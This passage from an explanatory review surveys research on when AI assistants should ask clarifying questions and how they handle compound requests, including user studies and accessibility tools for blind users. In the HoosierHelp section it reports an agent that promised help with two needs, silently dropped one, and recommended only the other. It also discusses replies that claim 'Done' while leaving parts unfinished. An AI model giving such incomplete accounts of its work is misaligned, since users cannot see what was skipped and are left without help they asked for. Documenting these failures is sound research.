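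Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyMT-Bench*, studied whether assistants should answer or ask again after a user replies to a clarifying question. They wrote 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and had a language model reply to each as six kinds of user, producing 6,120 short conversations. The assistant should answer if the reply is precise or the user refuses to clarify, and ask another question if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows how often some of the ten models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, made the right choice after the first reply.

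| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. That describes Qwen2.5 7B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often made the opposite mistake, asking another question in 63% of cases where the user had already replied precisely. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept questioning most users who had refused to say more. Models that asked readily did well when more questions were needed but badly otherwise.

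Luo and colleagues' own system, ClarifyAgent, splits the decision into five calls to the model. Separate calls extract the details given so far, guess what kind of user is replying, track which details are missing or conflicting, decide whether to ask, and write the response. This raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.2% to 88.4% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 57.9% to 88.0%. Part of the gain may be specific to the test, because ClarifyAgent sorts users into the same six types used to generate the conversations.

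### Wrong guesses in long tasks

If an assistant takes twenty steps after misreading a request, the user has to find the error and may have to redo the later steps. This makes L larger, so an early question is more useful in a long task, but an interruption is also more disruptive if the user has left the assistant to work alone.

Pu and colleagues measured how much asking questions helps in such tasks. They took office, programming and tool-use tasks that agents could handle reasonably well with complete instructions, removed important details and ran the agents again to see whether the omission mattered. This produced 285 incomplete tasks. The agents could ask a simulated user who knew the missing details. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. The table covers the 100 tool-use tasks.

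| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking questions recovered much but not all of the lost performance, and it helped less elsewhere. On the programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of its attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and rose from 69% to 91%. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 points.

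A vague phrase in a request, such as "the file", was sometimes more damaging than not mentioning a file at all, perhaps because it made the agent confident enough to pick one.

The agents asked fewer questions when their instructions discouraged interrupting the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was in the session and ready to help or that the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in 300 attempts with the available user and 124 with the executive. With the executive, it still kept about two thirds of the improvement that questions had brought, which means many of the extra questions had added little.

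A language model also checked the questions for faults. The most common fault was packing several questions into one, which AskBench training rewards most. Of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question, 38% also contained unnecessary ones.

#### Searches and conversations that go wrong early

*DiscoBench*, the test in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, covers ambiguity that arises partway through a search. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, each take several steps to answer and contain one to three unclear points, 463 in total. At each point, the agent can ask a simulated user for a clue to tell the possible matches apart. If it picks the wrong person or edition instead, every later search relies on that mistake.

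When the prompt gave no hint that the question might be unclear, the best model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, answered 43.1% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.8%. A prompt warning of possible ambiguity raised Gemini to 53.1%, but Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 39% even though it asked nearly twice as many questions. Across the ten models with results for both prompts, average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. More searching can't reveal which of two suitable people the user means, and models that kept searching instead of asking often did worse than those that guessed.

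*InteractComp* (2025) found an even larger gap with questions that lacked the details needed to identify the answer. The best of 17 models got 13.73% right, compared with 71.50% when it had the full context.

The same problem arises when a user adds details one message at a time. In the 2025 paper *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed over several messages. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instructions in one message. They often attempted a full answer too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then kept building on that first attempt. Newer models still performed 33% worse on average.

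*Intent Mismatch* (2026) instead attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and how the model interprets an incomplete message, and argues that larger models alone won't solve this. It reduced the drop by adding a second model, a mediator, that rewrites the user's messages as an explicit request before the assistant acts on them. Under either explanation, it helps to settle what the user wants before producing a full answer. But a mediator can only infer what the earlier messages suggest, so the assistant still has to ask for details the user hasn't mentioned.

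Luo and colleagues found a related pattern. Qwen2.5 7B chose correctly between asking and answering in 87% of first turns, 51% of second turns and 21% of third turns. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 89%, 64% and 80%. The third-turn figures cover only conversations in which the user's reply had been unhelpful, so they mostly measure whether a model asks again and aren't evidence that understanding declines steadily with every message.

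### How people respond to questions

Simulated users can't show whether real people find the questions annoying. Sun and colleagues recruited 33 people with programming experience to fix software problems with one of three agents: GPT-5, the 36-billion-parameter model before the researchers trained it, or the same model afterwards. The study covered 100 tasks with each agent. Participants chatted with the agent until the task was finished, then filled in a questionnaire.

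The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with about 35% for GPT-5 and the untrained model. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions, and they more often complained that the other two asked too few. Its overall rating was 3.75, close to GPT-5's 3.79 and above the untrained model's 3.45. It solved 71% of problems, compared with GPT-5's 85%, so its good rating was probably due in large part to how it communicated.

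Some participants still found the agent's questions excessive or generic, and it sometimes kept returning to the same questions when they didn't know the answer. It also asked more questions that took considerable effort to answer than the other agents did, even though training penalized them, evidently because the simulated user underestimated the effort some questions required. All the participants were programmers working on software tasks, so people asking about a purchase or an appointment may well want fewer questions.

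#### People check less after a question

A question can also change how carefully people read what comes next. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people recruited online. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions from a set of six that included buying earbuds, renting a flat and booking a group dinner. The assistant answered half of the participants immediately. It first asked the other half two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers.

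Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. When choosing a smart lock, for example, the user needed it installed within a week but might prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preference in two of the three parts, then wrote about 200 words, with one paragraph on each part.

Zheng and colleagues had prepared all the paragraphs in advance. Each participant saw three responses, one of which was correct. The other two each broke one stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the errors by comparing each response with them. They could accept a response unchanged, or mark the paragraphs they wanted changed and write a request.

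| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt understood (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

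All the differences in the table were statistically significant and small to moderate in size: 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.42 for evaluation time and 0.38 for the overall rate of accepting responses. General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly.

As intended, the questions reduced how often people asked for changes to suit their preferences, from 19% of responses to 11%, because the assistant had already taken those preferences into account. But people also spent less time reading and accepted wrong responses more often.

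The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who had answered questions accepted 60% of responses with an error in one of those parts, but 43% when the error was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about. The group without questions accepted a similar share, 39%. Participants who had answered questions also pointed out the error less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23% against 37%). Choosing self-installation and then reading a paragraph about it seems to have made that part feel settled, even though the lock would arrive too late.

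The evidence that people noticed fewer errors is weaker. When a response was wrong, participants wrote about the error 38% of the time without questions and 30% with them. They later said they had noticed it 50% and 40% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with questions also opened the linked sources less often, after 37% of responses compared with 46%, but this too could be chance.

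The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a response that matches one's preferences, because the two occurred together. The decisions also had no real consequences for the participants, who might have checked more carefully before spending their own money. All the errors in the experiment were broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted a source, so factual errors may be even easier to miss.

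The simple rule doesn't account for one of these results, that the group with questions accepted 13 percentage points more of the wrong responses. Suppose one response in ten contains some other error that would waste an hour of the user's time. The extra acceptance then wastes 0.1 × 0.13 × 60, or about 0.8 minutes per response. Answering the two questions takes about a minute, at half a minute each, so including this loss nearly doubles the time lost by asking. The assistant should still ask about the message to "Jon", where guessing wastes 3.2 minutes, but a question with a smaller benefit may no longer be worthwhile. This rough estimate ignores the time that people save by accepting correct responses sooner.

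An assistant can lower this cost by checking its own work where the user is likely to be less careful. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it recheck the requirements for any topic it has asked about, and show which requirements it has checked and which parts of the plan still rest on assumptions. In the smart lock example, once the user had chosen self-installation, the assistant would compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline. The researchers also suggest asking the user to compare the plan with the requirements before accepting it, but only for important decisions, because this adds another question.

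## Requests that contain several tasks

An assistant can understand every word of a compound request and still do only half of what the user wanted. To handle such a request fully, a system has to do five things:

1. Find the parts. "Turn off the lights and the heating" has one verb but two tasks, while "find a bed and breakfast" is a single task in spite of the "and".
2. Settle which words belong to which part. In "book a taxi and a table for seven o'clock", the time may apply only to the table, and then the taxi has to come earlier.
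3. Work out the order, including whether one part needs the result of another.
4. Carry out each part.
5. Report what it did and what it didn't do.

An assistant built on a language model often does the first three together while choosing its tool calls, so it may never produce a list of parts to check. A developer can have the system split the message first, but a simple split can go wrong, as the clinic message shows.

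### Two structures for the clinic message

With the spelling corrected, the message reads "remind me to call the clinic and move my appointment to Tuesday". The assistant's task depends on whether "remind me to" applies only to calling the clinic or also to moving the appointment.

| | One reminder | A reminder and a calendar change |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Sets a reminder: "Call the clinic and move appointment to Tuesday" | Sets a reminder: "Call the clinic". Moves an appointment in the calendar to Tuesday |
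| Who moves the appointment | The user, probably during the call | The assistant |
| What it still needs to know | When to remind the user | When to remind the user, which appointment to move, and the time on Tuesday |
| Result if the user meant the other | The calendar is out of date, but the reminder still mentions the move | The calendar shows Tuesday, but the clinic may expect the user on the original day |

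A program that splits the message at "and" will always produce the second structure, while the older kind of reminder command will always produce the first. The user's calendar can help an assistant choose between them. If the only appointment is at the clinic, the user more likely wants a single reminder, because the clinic has to agree to the new time. If the only appointment is a haircut, the user probably wants the assistant to change the calendar.

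If the calendar doesn't show which meaning the user intended and the user isn't available to answer a clarifying question, setting a single reminder is the safer guess. The assistant can reply, "I'll remind you to call the clinic and move your appointment. I haven't changed your calendar." A user who wanted the assistant to move the appointment will then know that it still needs to be moved.

### Independent, sequential and conditional parts

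The plan-reuse paper by Li and colleagues also gives the example of a driver who asks a car to lower the front right window, raise the rear left one, turn on the wipers and play music by David Tao. These four tasks are independent, so a system can split the request and carry them out in any order or all at once. Li and colleagues suggest splitting it with a classifier that recognises several intents in one sentence, though they didn't test this.

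Their other example is a request to set the air conditioner to cool to 26 °C if the room is warmer than 28 °C. Splitting this sentence produces a remark about the temperature and an unconditional command. The system would then start cooling a room at 27 °C, although the user set the limit at 28 °C. Li and colleagues conclude that such sentences need a separate model, which they leave to future work. Even a system that keeps the condition must either check the temperature once or monitor it continuously. If it checks only once, in the morning, it may never turn on the cooling.

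In a sequential request, a later task needs the result of an earlier one. If a system splits "find the clinic's number and text it to Anna" into two separate requests, the second makes no sense alone because "it" refers to the clinic's number. The system has to keep that link and wait for the number before sending the text.

| Relation between parts | When a part can start | If something fails |
|---|---|---|
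| Independent | At any time | The other parts can go ahead |
| Sequential | After the part it depends on | Parts that need the missing result must stop |
| Conditional | After the check, and only if the condition holds | If the check fails, the action should wait |

Longer tasks combine these relations. Li and colleagues have the language model note which earlier steps each step of the ticket plan depends on. The weather, flight, train and schedule searches all need the travel date. The price comparison needs the flight and train results, and the final recommendation needs the comparison, the weather and the schedule. The four searches can run at the same time, so the seven steps take four rounds.

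The order in which a user lists tasks isn't always the safest order for doing them. If a user says "cancel my Thursday appointment and book one for Tuesday" and the assistant cancels first, the user may lose the Thursday appointment and then find that Tuesday is full. The assistant should book Tuesday first, if the clinic allows it, and then cancel Thursday.

### How errors add up

If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is the product of their separate chances:

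P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an assistant completes each part of a request correctly 95% of the time, and the parts succeed or fail independently, it completes every part of a two-part request about 90% of the time, a four-part request about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and an eight-part request about 66% of the time. To complete all four parts of a request 95% of the time, it would have to complete each part correctly about 98.7% of the time.

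The parts of a request rarely have the same success rate. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o, now an old model, followed single writing instructions 62% to 100% of the time, depending on the instruction. It always followed a ban on commas but did much worse on a rule about how many times a specific character should appear. If four instructions have success rates of 100%, 100%, 98% and 62%, the expected rate of following all four is about 61%. Using their average of 90% for each would give 66%, so averaging makes the combined request look easier than it is.

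The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a user says, "Move the dentist to Tuesday, and for that day book a taxi, set an alarm and ask Anna to feed the cat." If the assistant misreads the day 5% of the time and makes no other mistakes, each part still succeeds 95% of the time, but all four succeed together 95% of the time instead of 81%. In the other 5%, all four are wrong. The user therefore encounters errors less often but has more to undo each time.

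In a sequence, one failure can stop everything after it. If each of four steps succeeds 95% of the time once the previous one has succeeded, the whole sequence succeeds 81% of the time, the same as four independent tasks with a 95% success rate. But the last step also succeeds only 81% of the time, and the average number of completed steps falls from 3.8 to about 3.5. Tasks can also interfere with each other, so that each succeeds less often than it would alone and the chance of completing them all is lower than this calculation gives.

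#### The formula applied to a real test

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, introduced WildToolBench, a set of 256 conversations with four tasks each. They based the conversations on typical patterns in real users' logs, had language models draft them, and had people rewrite and check the drafts. They tested 57 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best one completed all four tasks in only 14.5% of conversations. The next table compares such completion rates with those the formula predicts from each model's average success per task.

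| Model | Single tasks correct | All four correct, predicted | All four correct, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 61.0% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 10.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

The low scores for whole conversations therefore come mostly from multiplying the success rates for individual tasks. The actual scores are slightly higher than predicted, probably because some conversations are easier than others and a model tends to get several tasks right in the easier ones. The four tasks came in separate messages, so the table tests the arithmetic but doesn't show how models handle a single request with several tasks.

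### Several tool calls in one message

A quarter of the WildToolBench tasks combine several simple needs in one message and require more than one tool call. Yu and colleagues accept any valid order. For example, "find the clinic's number, text it to Anna and turn off the kitchen light" has five valid orders. The assistant must find the number before texting it, but it can turn off the light before, between or after those two steps, or at the same time as either of them. A call that fits none of the valid orders fails the task.

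| Model | One tool call | Several independent calls | Calls in sequence | Both kinds combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 54.8% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 53.5% | 31.3% | 21.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 57.8% | 51.6% | 31.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 43.3% | 37.5% | 16.7% |

Models scored only slightly lower on independent calls than on a single call, but much lower when some calls depended on others. The scores for sequences are weak evidence because they are all multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from only 16 tasks. The combined group is larger, and no model scored above 25% on it. Many tasks also relied on details from earlier messages, so the scores don't isolate the difficulty of ordering the calls.

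### When an agent forgets one of two needs

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested compound requests where an omission could be serious. Agents helped users, simulated by GPT-4.1 mini, find social services such as food or housing aid in a database of 3,971 real services in Indiana. Half of the 240 conversations involved one need and half involved two. The agent could ask questions and search the database, and had to select the right service for each need within eight turns.

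In one conversation, a user asked for help with public safety and food. The agent, Qwen3.6 35B, said it could help with both. The user then gave one postcode for both needs and asked for a public-safety service open 24 hours a day and food assistance on Thursday between 5 and 6 pm. The agent searched for public safety with the right postcode and hours and found a police department, but it never searched for food. It ended the conversation by recommending only the police department.

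This agent identified both parts of the request and attached the right details to the one it handled, but didn't act on the other. Its instructions may have contributed, because they told it to search for each need separately but also to make its final recommendation as soon as a search returned a match. An agent that followed the second rule too literally would stop after the first successful search. Li, Sun and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the failure and don't report how often it happened.

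Their overall results show no general penalty for requests with two needs. The last column of the table is the square of the one-need score, which is the score expected if the assistant failed on each need independently.

| Model | Right service, one need | Both services right, two needs | Two needs, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 68.3% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 64.2% | 41.2% |
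| Qwen3.6 35B | 64.2% | 59.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 64.2% | 50.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.5% | 57.5% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.7% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.2% | 31.7% | 35.0% |

Six of the seven models did much better with two needs than the formula predicts, probably because the main difficulties affected the whole conversation, so an agent that coped with them for one need could usually cope with them for the other. For example, GPT-5.4 selected the right services in 19% of conversations when users contradicted themselves, compared with 81% when users were cooperative. The exception, GPT-OSS, took 7.4 turns on average with two needs and 5.9 with one, so it may often have run out of turns.

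An agent could find the right service without keeping track of every detail. The best model on this measure, GPT-5.4, used exactly the right search conditions in only 39% of conversations. In real use, a missing condition could send someone to an office that is closed when they can go, or that requires a document they don't have.

### Several questions at once

Models do much better when the parts are similar and need no actions. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) gave 13 models 53,100 prompts that each contained several problems. The models handled problems from a single dataset about as well together as separately. An earlier version, *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once* (Wang, Kodner and Rambow, 2024), gives detailed figures for seven models, all now old, that classified short texts, for instance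 as positive or negative reviews. They classified 75.5% correctly when given one text at a time and 72.3% when given batches of three to 100.

Results were worse when the prompt mixed reasoning problems from different datasets, which is closer to a typical compound request than a list of reviews is. They were also worse when the models had to list the numbers of all the texts with a certain label. Accuracy was 12 points lower than in the ordinary batches when one prompt covered every label, and 32 points lower when each label had a separate prompt, in which case the models often put the same text under two labels. Nearly all the models could select numbers accurately when the prompt already showed the correct labels, but they had trouble combining selection with classification.

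Adding different tasks to a prompt doesn't always make a model perform worse. *Degradation of Multi-Task Prompting Across Six NLP Tasks and LLM Families* (2025) tested six small open models on 500 film reviews, with up to six tasks in one prompt, including translation, naming the emotion and listing the people mentioned. Qwen3 4B's performance stayed stable as the number of tasks grew, while Gemma 3 4B and Granite 3.1 3B became much worse at some tasks. Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek R1 7B improved on certain tasks.

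Open questions are harder to combine because each needs a full answer. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) built 1,500 compound questions for *Compound-QA*, such as one that asks why online learning spread and what its effects are. A language model judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer written by GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B and InternLM 2.5 7B, both now old, did substantially worse when they received the parts together than when they received them one at a time. Their answers to the compound questions were also much shorter, which may explain part of the drop.

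When Hou and colleagues reordered three unrelated questions, the one in the middle tended to get the weakest answer, though the differences were only a few points. The typical errors they describe are leaving out a question, blending two related questions into one answer, and drifting off topic. A newer and larger model, Qwen3 32B, matched or beat the reference answers in 76% to 91% of cases, compared with at most 56% for the smaller models from 2024. The evidence that combining tasks makes answers much worse therefore comes mainly from small, older models.

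### Many tasks or many conditions

"Write to the clinic, keep it under 100 words and don't mention my diagnosis" is one task with two conditions. An assistant that treats "keep it under 100 words" as a separate task has misunderstood the request. Missing a condition spoils the only result, whereas if the assistant misses one of several independent tasks, the others are still useful.

Studies of requests with many conditions reach very different conclusions, partly because they score success differently. The 2025 IFScale test had models write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The software company Arize reran the test in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The older models began to lose track at about 200 to 300 words, while GPT-5.5 included about 99% of 5,000. That report still lacked about 50 words, so it would fail a test that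 required all of them. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, used this stricter standard for formatting rules, such as writing in capitals or ending with a certain phrase. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, followed a single rule 99% of the time but all of five rules only 47.5% of the time. If the failures had been independent, it would have followed all five about 95% of the time, so the rules probably interfered with each other. Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 100% to 83%. These figures come from one run with ten prompts per combination of settings. In a larger experiment, adding unrelated questions to a request also lowered compliance with a formatting rule, by as much as 21 percentage points.

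### Reporting a partly completed request

An assistant may complete only some parts of a compound request. In WildToolBench, Claude Sonnet 4 fully completed 25% of the tasks that combined independent and sequential calls, but it completed an average of 46% of the steps in those tasks. A reply that says only "Done" would hide the unfinished parts, and so would one that describes only the successful parts, as when the HoosierHelp agent recommended a police department but no food service.

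People can easily miss a skipped task because nothing in the reply is wrong. The risk is greater in a spoken exchange or for someone who can't glance at the screen. Savant, an assistant for blind computer users, also failed on some two-part commands.

A developer can guard against this by storing the list of parts outside the model when the request arrives. Ordinary software then marks a part as complete only when the tool confirms it, and the assistant can't finish until every part has a status. "Failed" and "not done" aren't specific enough, because the user's next step depends on the reason:

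| Status | Example of what to tell the user |
|---|---|
| Done | "I've set a reminder to call the clinic." |
| Waiting for a detail | "I haven't moved your appointment because there are two this week. Which one do you mean?" |
| Condition not met | "The room is at 25 °C, so I haven't turned on the cooling." |
| Failed | "I couldn't find the clinic's number." |
| Not attempted | "I haven't texted Anna, because I don't have the number yet." |

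The first two rows would make a good reply to the clinic message if the user wanted both a reminder and a calendar change. The assistant does the part it is sure of and asks about the other, which works because the two parts are independent. If the user had asked to cancel one appointment and book another, it would be better to settle the missing details before changing either. Listing the parts also can't correct the mistake if the assistant divided the request wrongly. If the user wanted one reminder that covered both the call and the move, the software would mark two parts as complete and the calendar would still be wrong.

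## What misunderstanding costs people who rely on assistants

Many people with a disability, and some older people, can't spot an assistant's mistake and fix it by hand, as someone who can see the screen and use a keyboard usually can. A misreading causes them more trouble because errors can be harder to find, each correction takes longer, and there may be no other easy way to do the task.

### Finding, fixing and working around an error

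Blind people use a computer or phone with a *screen reader*, software that speaks the contents of the screen. A listener hears one item at a time and can't glance back over the whole message. Some errors are also inaudible, such as "Jon" for "John."

People may not know that a device can confuse words that sound alike. In *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*, Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested communication aids with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. One woman dictated "Sunday" to a prototype that draws the word it recognises, and it drew an ice-cream sundae. She said that without the picture she wouldn't have known such a mix-up could happen.

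Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Perceptions of Blind Adults on Non-Visual Mobile Text Entry*, interviewed 12 legally blind adults. Most said they could fairly easily detect an error when the phone read the text back, though noisy places made this harder. The interviews can't show how many errors nobody noticed, but for these people the main difficulty was correcting a mistake. A few didn't know how to move the cursor back to the wrong word, so they deleted everything and started again, or sent a second message to correct the first.

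*GestureVoice* (Khanna, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) timed eight blind, experienced iPhone users as they corrected text. They took an average of 4.5 minutes to correct a single sentence, including 3.28 minutes to move the cursor to the error. To choose whether a swipe moves by character, word or sentence, they had to make a two-finger twisting gesture that many found difficult. Half preferred to press backspace repeatedly until they reached the error. Half also said their main way of correcting text by voice was to delete the whole message and dictate it again, which can introduce new errors. The paper elsewhere estimates 17 minutes for a document with ten errors, or 1.7 minutes each, so the 4.5 minutes may be at the high end.

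These times change the result of the rule for when to ask a question. In the earlier example, the assistant saved a draft to John with a 32% chance that the name was wrong. Guessing was better than asking a half-minute question because a wrong guess took only a minute to fix. If the fix takes 4.5 minutes, guessing takes about 1.4 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. Even with a 1.7-minute fix, guessing takes slightly longer on average than asking. The question may take longer to hear than to read, but with a 4.5-minute fix, asking still saves time unless the question takes nearly three times as long.

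Some people have no easy alternative when an assistant misunderstands them. For many people with motor impairments, voice is the most workable way to use a device, or the only one (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026, *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*). Blind people can often use a keyboard but may still be unable to reach the function they need. In tests of Savant, an assistant for blind computer users, participants using only a screen reader completed 6 of 22 tasks.

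### How Savant turns a command into an action

Savant uses GPT-4, now an old model, to replace long sequences of keystrokes with a spoken command. To narrow the margins in Microsoft Word, a screen-reader user normally opens the ribbon, moves to the Layout tab, then Margins, and selects Narrow. Other programs need different keys, even for the same function. With Savant, the user can say "set the margin to narrow" in any program that has such a setting.

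To prepare Savant for each program, its software opens every menu and tab, including those that hide further controls, and stores the controls in a tree that records how to reach each one. It then pairs each control with its possible values, such as Narrow for Margins, and GPT-4 writes an example command for every pair. Two researchers checked these examples and kept about 1,200, covering 11 programs.

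When the user speaks, Savant works in five steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the command into text.
2. BERT, an older language model, finds the stored examples closest in meaning, such as "Change the margin to narrow".
3. GPT-4 receives the command and the examples, and outputs one control and one value: Margins, Narrow.
4. Ordinary software looks up that control in the tree and carries out the screen-reader steps that lead to it.
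5. Savant announces the result or, if the action failed, asks the user to give the command again.

GPT-4 only has to identify the control, because the route comes from the tree. It can therefore choose the wrong control but can't make up a menu.

Savant also has a simple check for ambiguity. In Notepad, "erase the highlighted text" could mean delete or cut. GPT-4 can produce several ranked outputs, and Savant asks the user to choose only when they differ. If the outputs all name the same wrong control, Savant carries out the action without asking. When Savant did offer a choice, participants sometimes needed longer to work out which control was right.

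#### Commands that Savant misread

To collect realistic commands, Savant's developers ran a *Wizard-of-Oz study*, in which a researcher posed as the software. Eleven blind people spoke 145 commands for tasks in Excel, Gmail, File Explorer, Word and Zoom. Savant later chose the right control and value for 113 of these commands, or 78%. Some of the hand-written examples used to build the system came from the same study, which may have raised the score a little.

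Most of the errors came from commands that contained several instructions. For example, many participants asked Savant to copy a picture and paste it into another folder in a single command. GPT-4 could output only one control and one value, so it could not have answered such a request correctly even if it understood it. A newer model in the same design would fail in the same way. The developers would have to let the model output a list of actions, and they suggest splitting complex commands into single ones first. Savant would then have to work out the order of the steps and which ones depend on others, as with any compound request.

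#### Results with blind users

Eleven other blind people then tried Savant on everyday tasks in six programs, such as inserting a pie chart in Excel or sorting emails by date in Outlook. They also worked with the screen reader JAWS alone and with AccessBolt, an earlier tool that gathers a program's visible controls in one pop-up window.

| Measure | JAWS alone | AccessBolt | Savant |
|---|---|---|---|
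| Tasks completed | 6 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Average time per task | 395 seconds | 159 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Average key presses | 319 | 163 | 44 |

The denominators of 22 are hard to reconcile with the described design. Each of the 11 participants used two programs under each condition, with two tasks per program, which would make 44 attempts per condition, so the completion rates are best read as approximate.

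The average time for JAWS mostly reflects people giving up. Its median was seven minutes, the longest that anyone kept trying before giving up. In half of the 16 failures, participants had searched the visible controls without realising that the one they wanted was inside a closed menu. AccessBolt lists only visible controls, so it misses these too. Savant's advantage came largely from its stored tree, which already contained the hidden controls.

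Participants attempted 22 tasks with Savant, the best of the three tools. They completed 11 at the first attempt and 7 after repeating or rewording the command, and never completed the other 4. The repeats lengthened the average time. The developers attribute the wrong responses to speech recognition errors and to compound commands, such as "Select this cell and add a note".

With a current model, users would probably have to reword requests less often and would get faster responses, since they spent most of their time with Savant waiting for GPT-4. A current model wouldn't help someone who can't speak aloud in a library or a meeting, and one participant asked for a keyboard alternative for those situations.

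### Asking for help without knowing the right words

Savant acts for the user, while AskEase explains how to do the task. AskEase, which Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Struggle to Success*, is an add-on they built on GPT-5 for the screen reader NVDA. A user types a question and gets a numbered list of keyboard steps, which they can go through without leaving their current program.

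AskEase fills in many details that people leave out. With each question, it sends the model a screenshot, the program's name and the selected item, along with relevant passages from help documents and the earlier conversation. If the user gets stuck on a step, it also sends recent key presses and what the screen reader said.

In the study, one participant asked an ordinary assistant for help without naming the program and got instructions for three or four different text editors. Only two of the 12 participants told their usual tools that they used a screen reader or wanted non-visual instructions, so the answers often told them to click on things. A sighted user can skip irrelevant instructions at a glance, but a screen-reader user has to listen to them or navigate past them.

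The participants, all blind, attempted unfamiliar tasks in Word or Excel, two with AskEase and two with their own choice of search engine or AI assistant, with a limit of 20 minutes. They completed an average of 1.5 tasks with AskEase and 0.5 with their usual tools. Six people completed both tasks with AskEase, and two did so with their usual tools. Chen and colleagues deliberately recruited people who didn't know the programs well, so experienced users would probably benefit less.

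Some requests remained ambiguous even with all this context. One participant needed every ID number in a column to show seven digits, with zeros added at the front where necessary. She called the column "rows" and asked how to make all the numbers "start with 0". AskEase explained how to put a single zero in front of each number, so an ID of 4821 would have become 04821 instead of 0004821.

AskEase's instructions told the model to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but here it took the question literally. A newer model might recognise that people often want leading zeros in ID numbers, or ask how many digits each number should have. It still couldn't know that each number needed seven digits unless that appeared on the screen or the user said so. The participant also didn't know the usual term for what she wanted, so asking her to rephrase might not have helped. "Should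 every number have the same length?" would have been easier for her to answer.

AskEase could also give wrong steps. It suggested a shortcut that another program had already taken over, and in a separate test it described menus in Chrome that don't exist. In that test, two of the researchers followed its instructions for 45 tasks with the display turned off. The first answer was enough for 18 tasks, and another 25 needed up to three requests for adjusted instructions. Each answer took eight to ten seconds to arrive, and the user then had to listen to it. Better models and more complete help documents should reduce the number of wrong steps. The two remaining tasks failed for a different reason. At least one required dragging with a mouse, which can't be done from the keyboard whatever the instructions.

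Having software do the task isn't necessarily safer. A programmer who used his usual tool, a coding agent, finished both Excel tasks faster than any other participant. But the agent left his file empty, and he had to duplicate the file by hand before he could continue. Someone with less technical experience might not have known how to recover.

### Older adults and voice assistants at home

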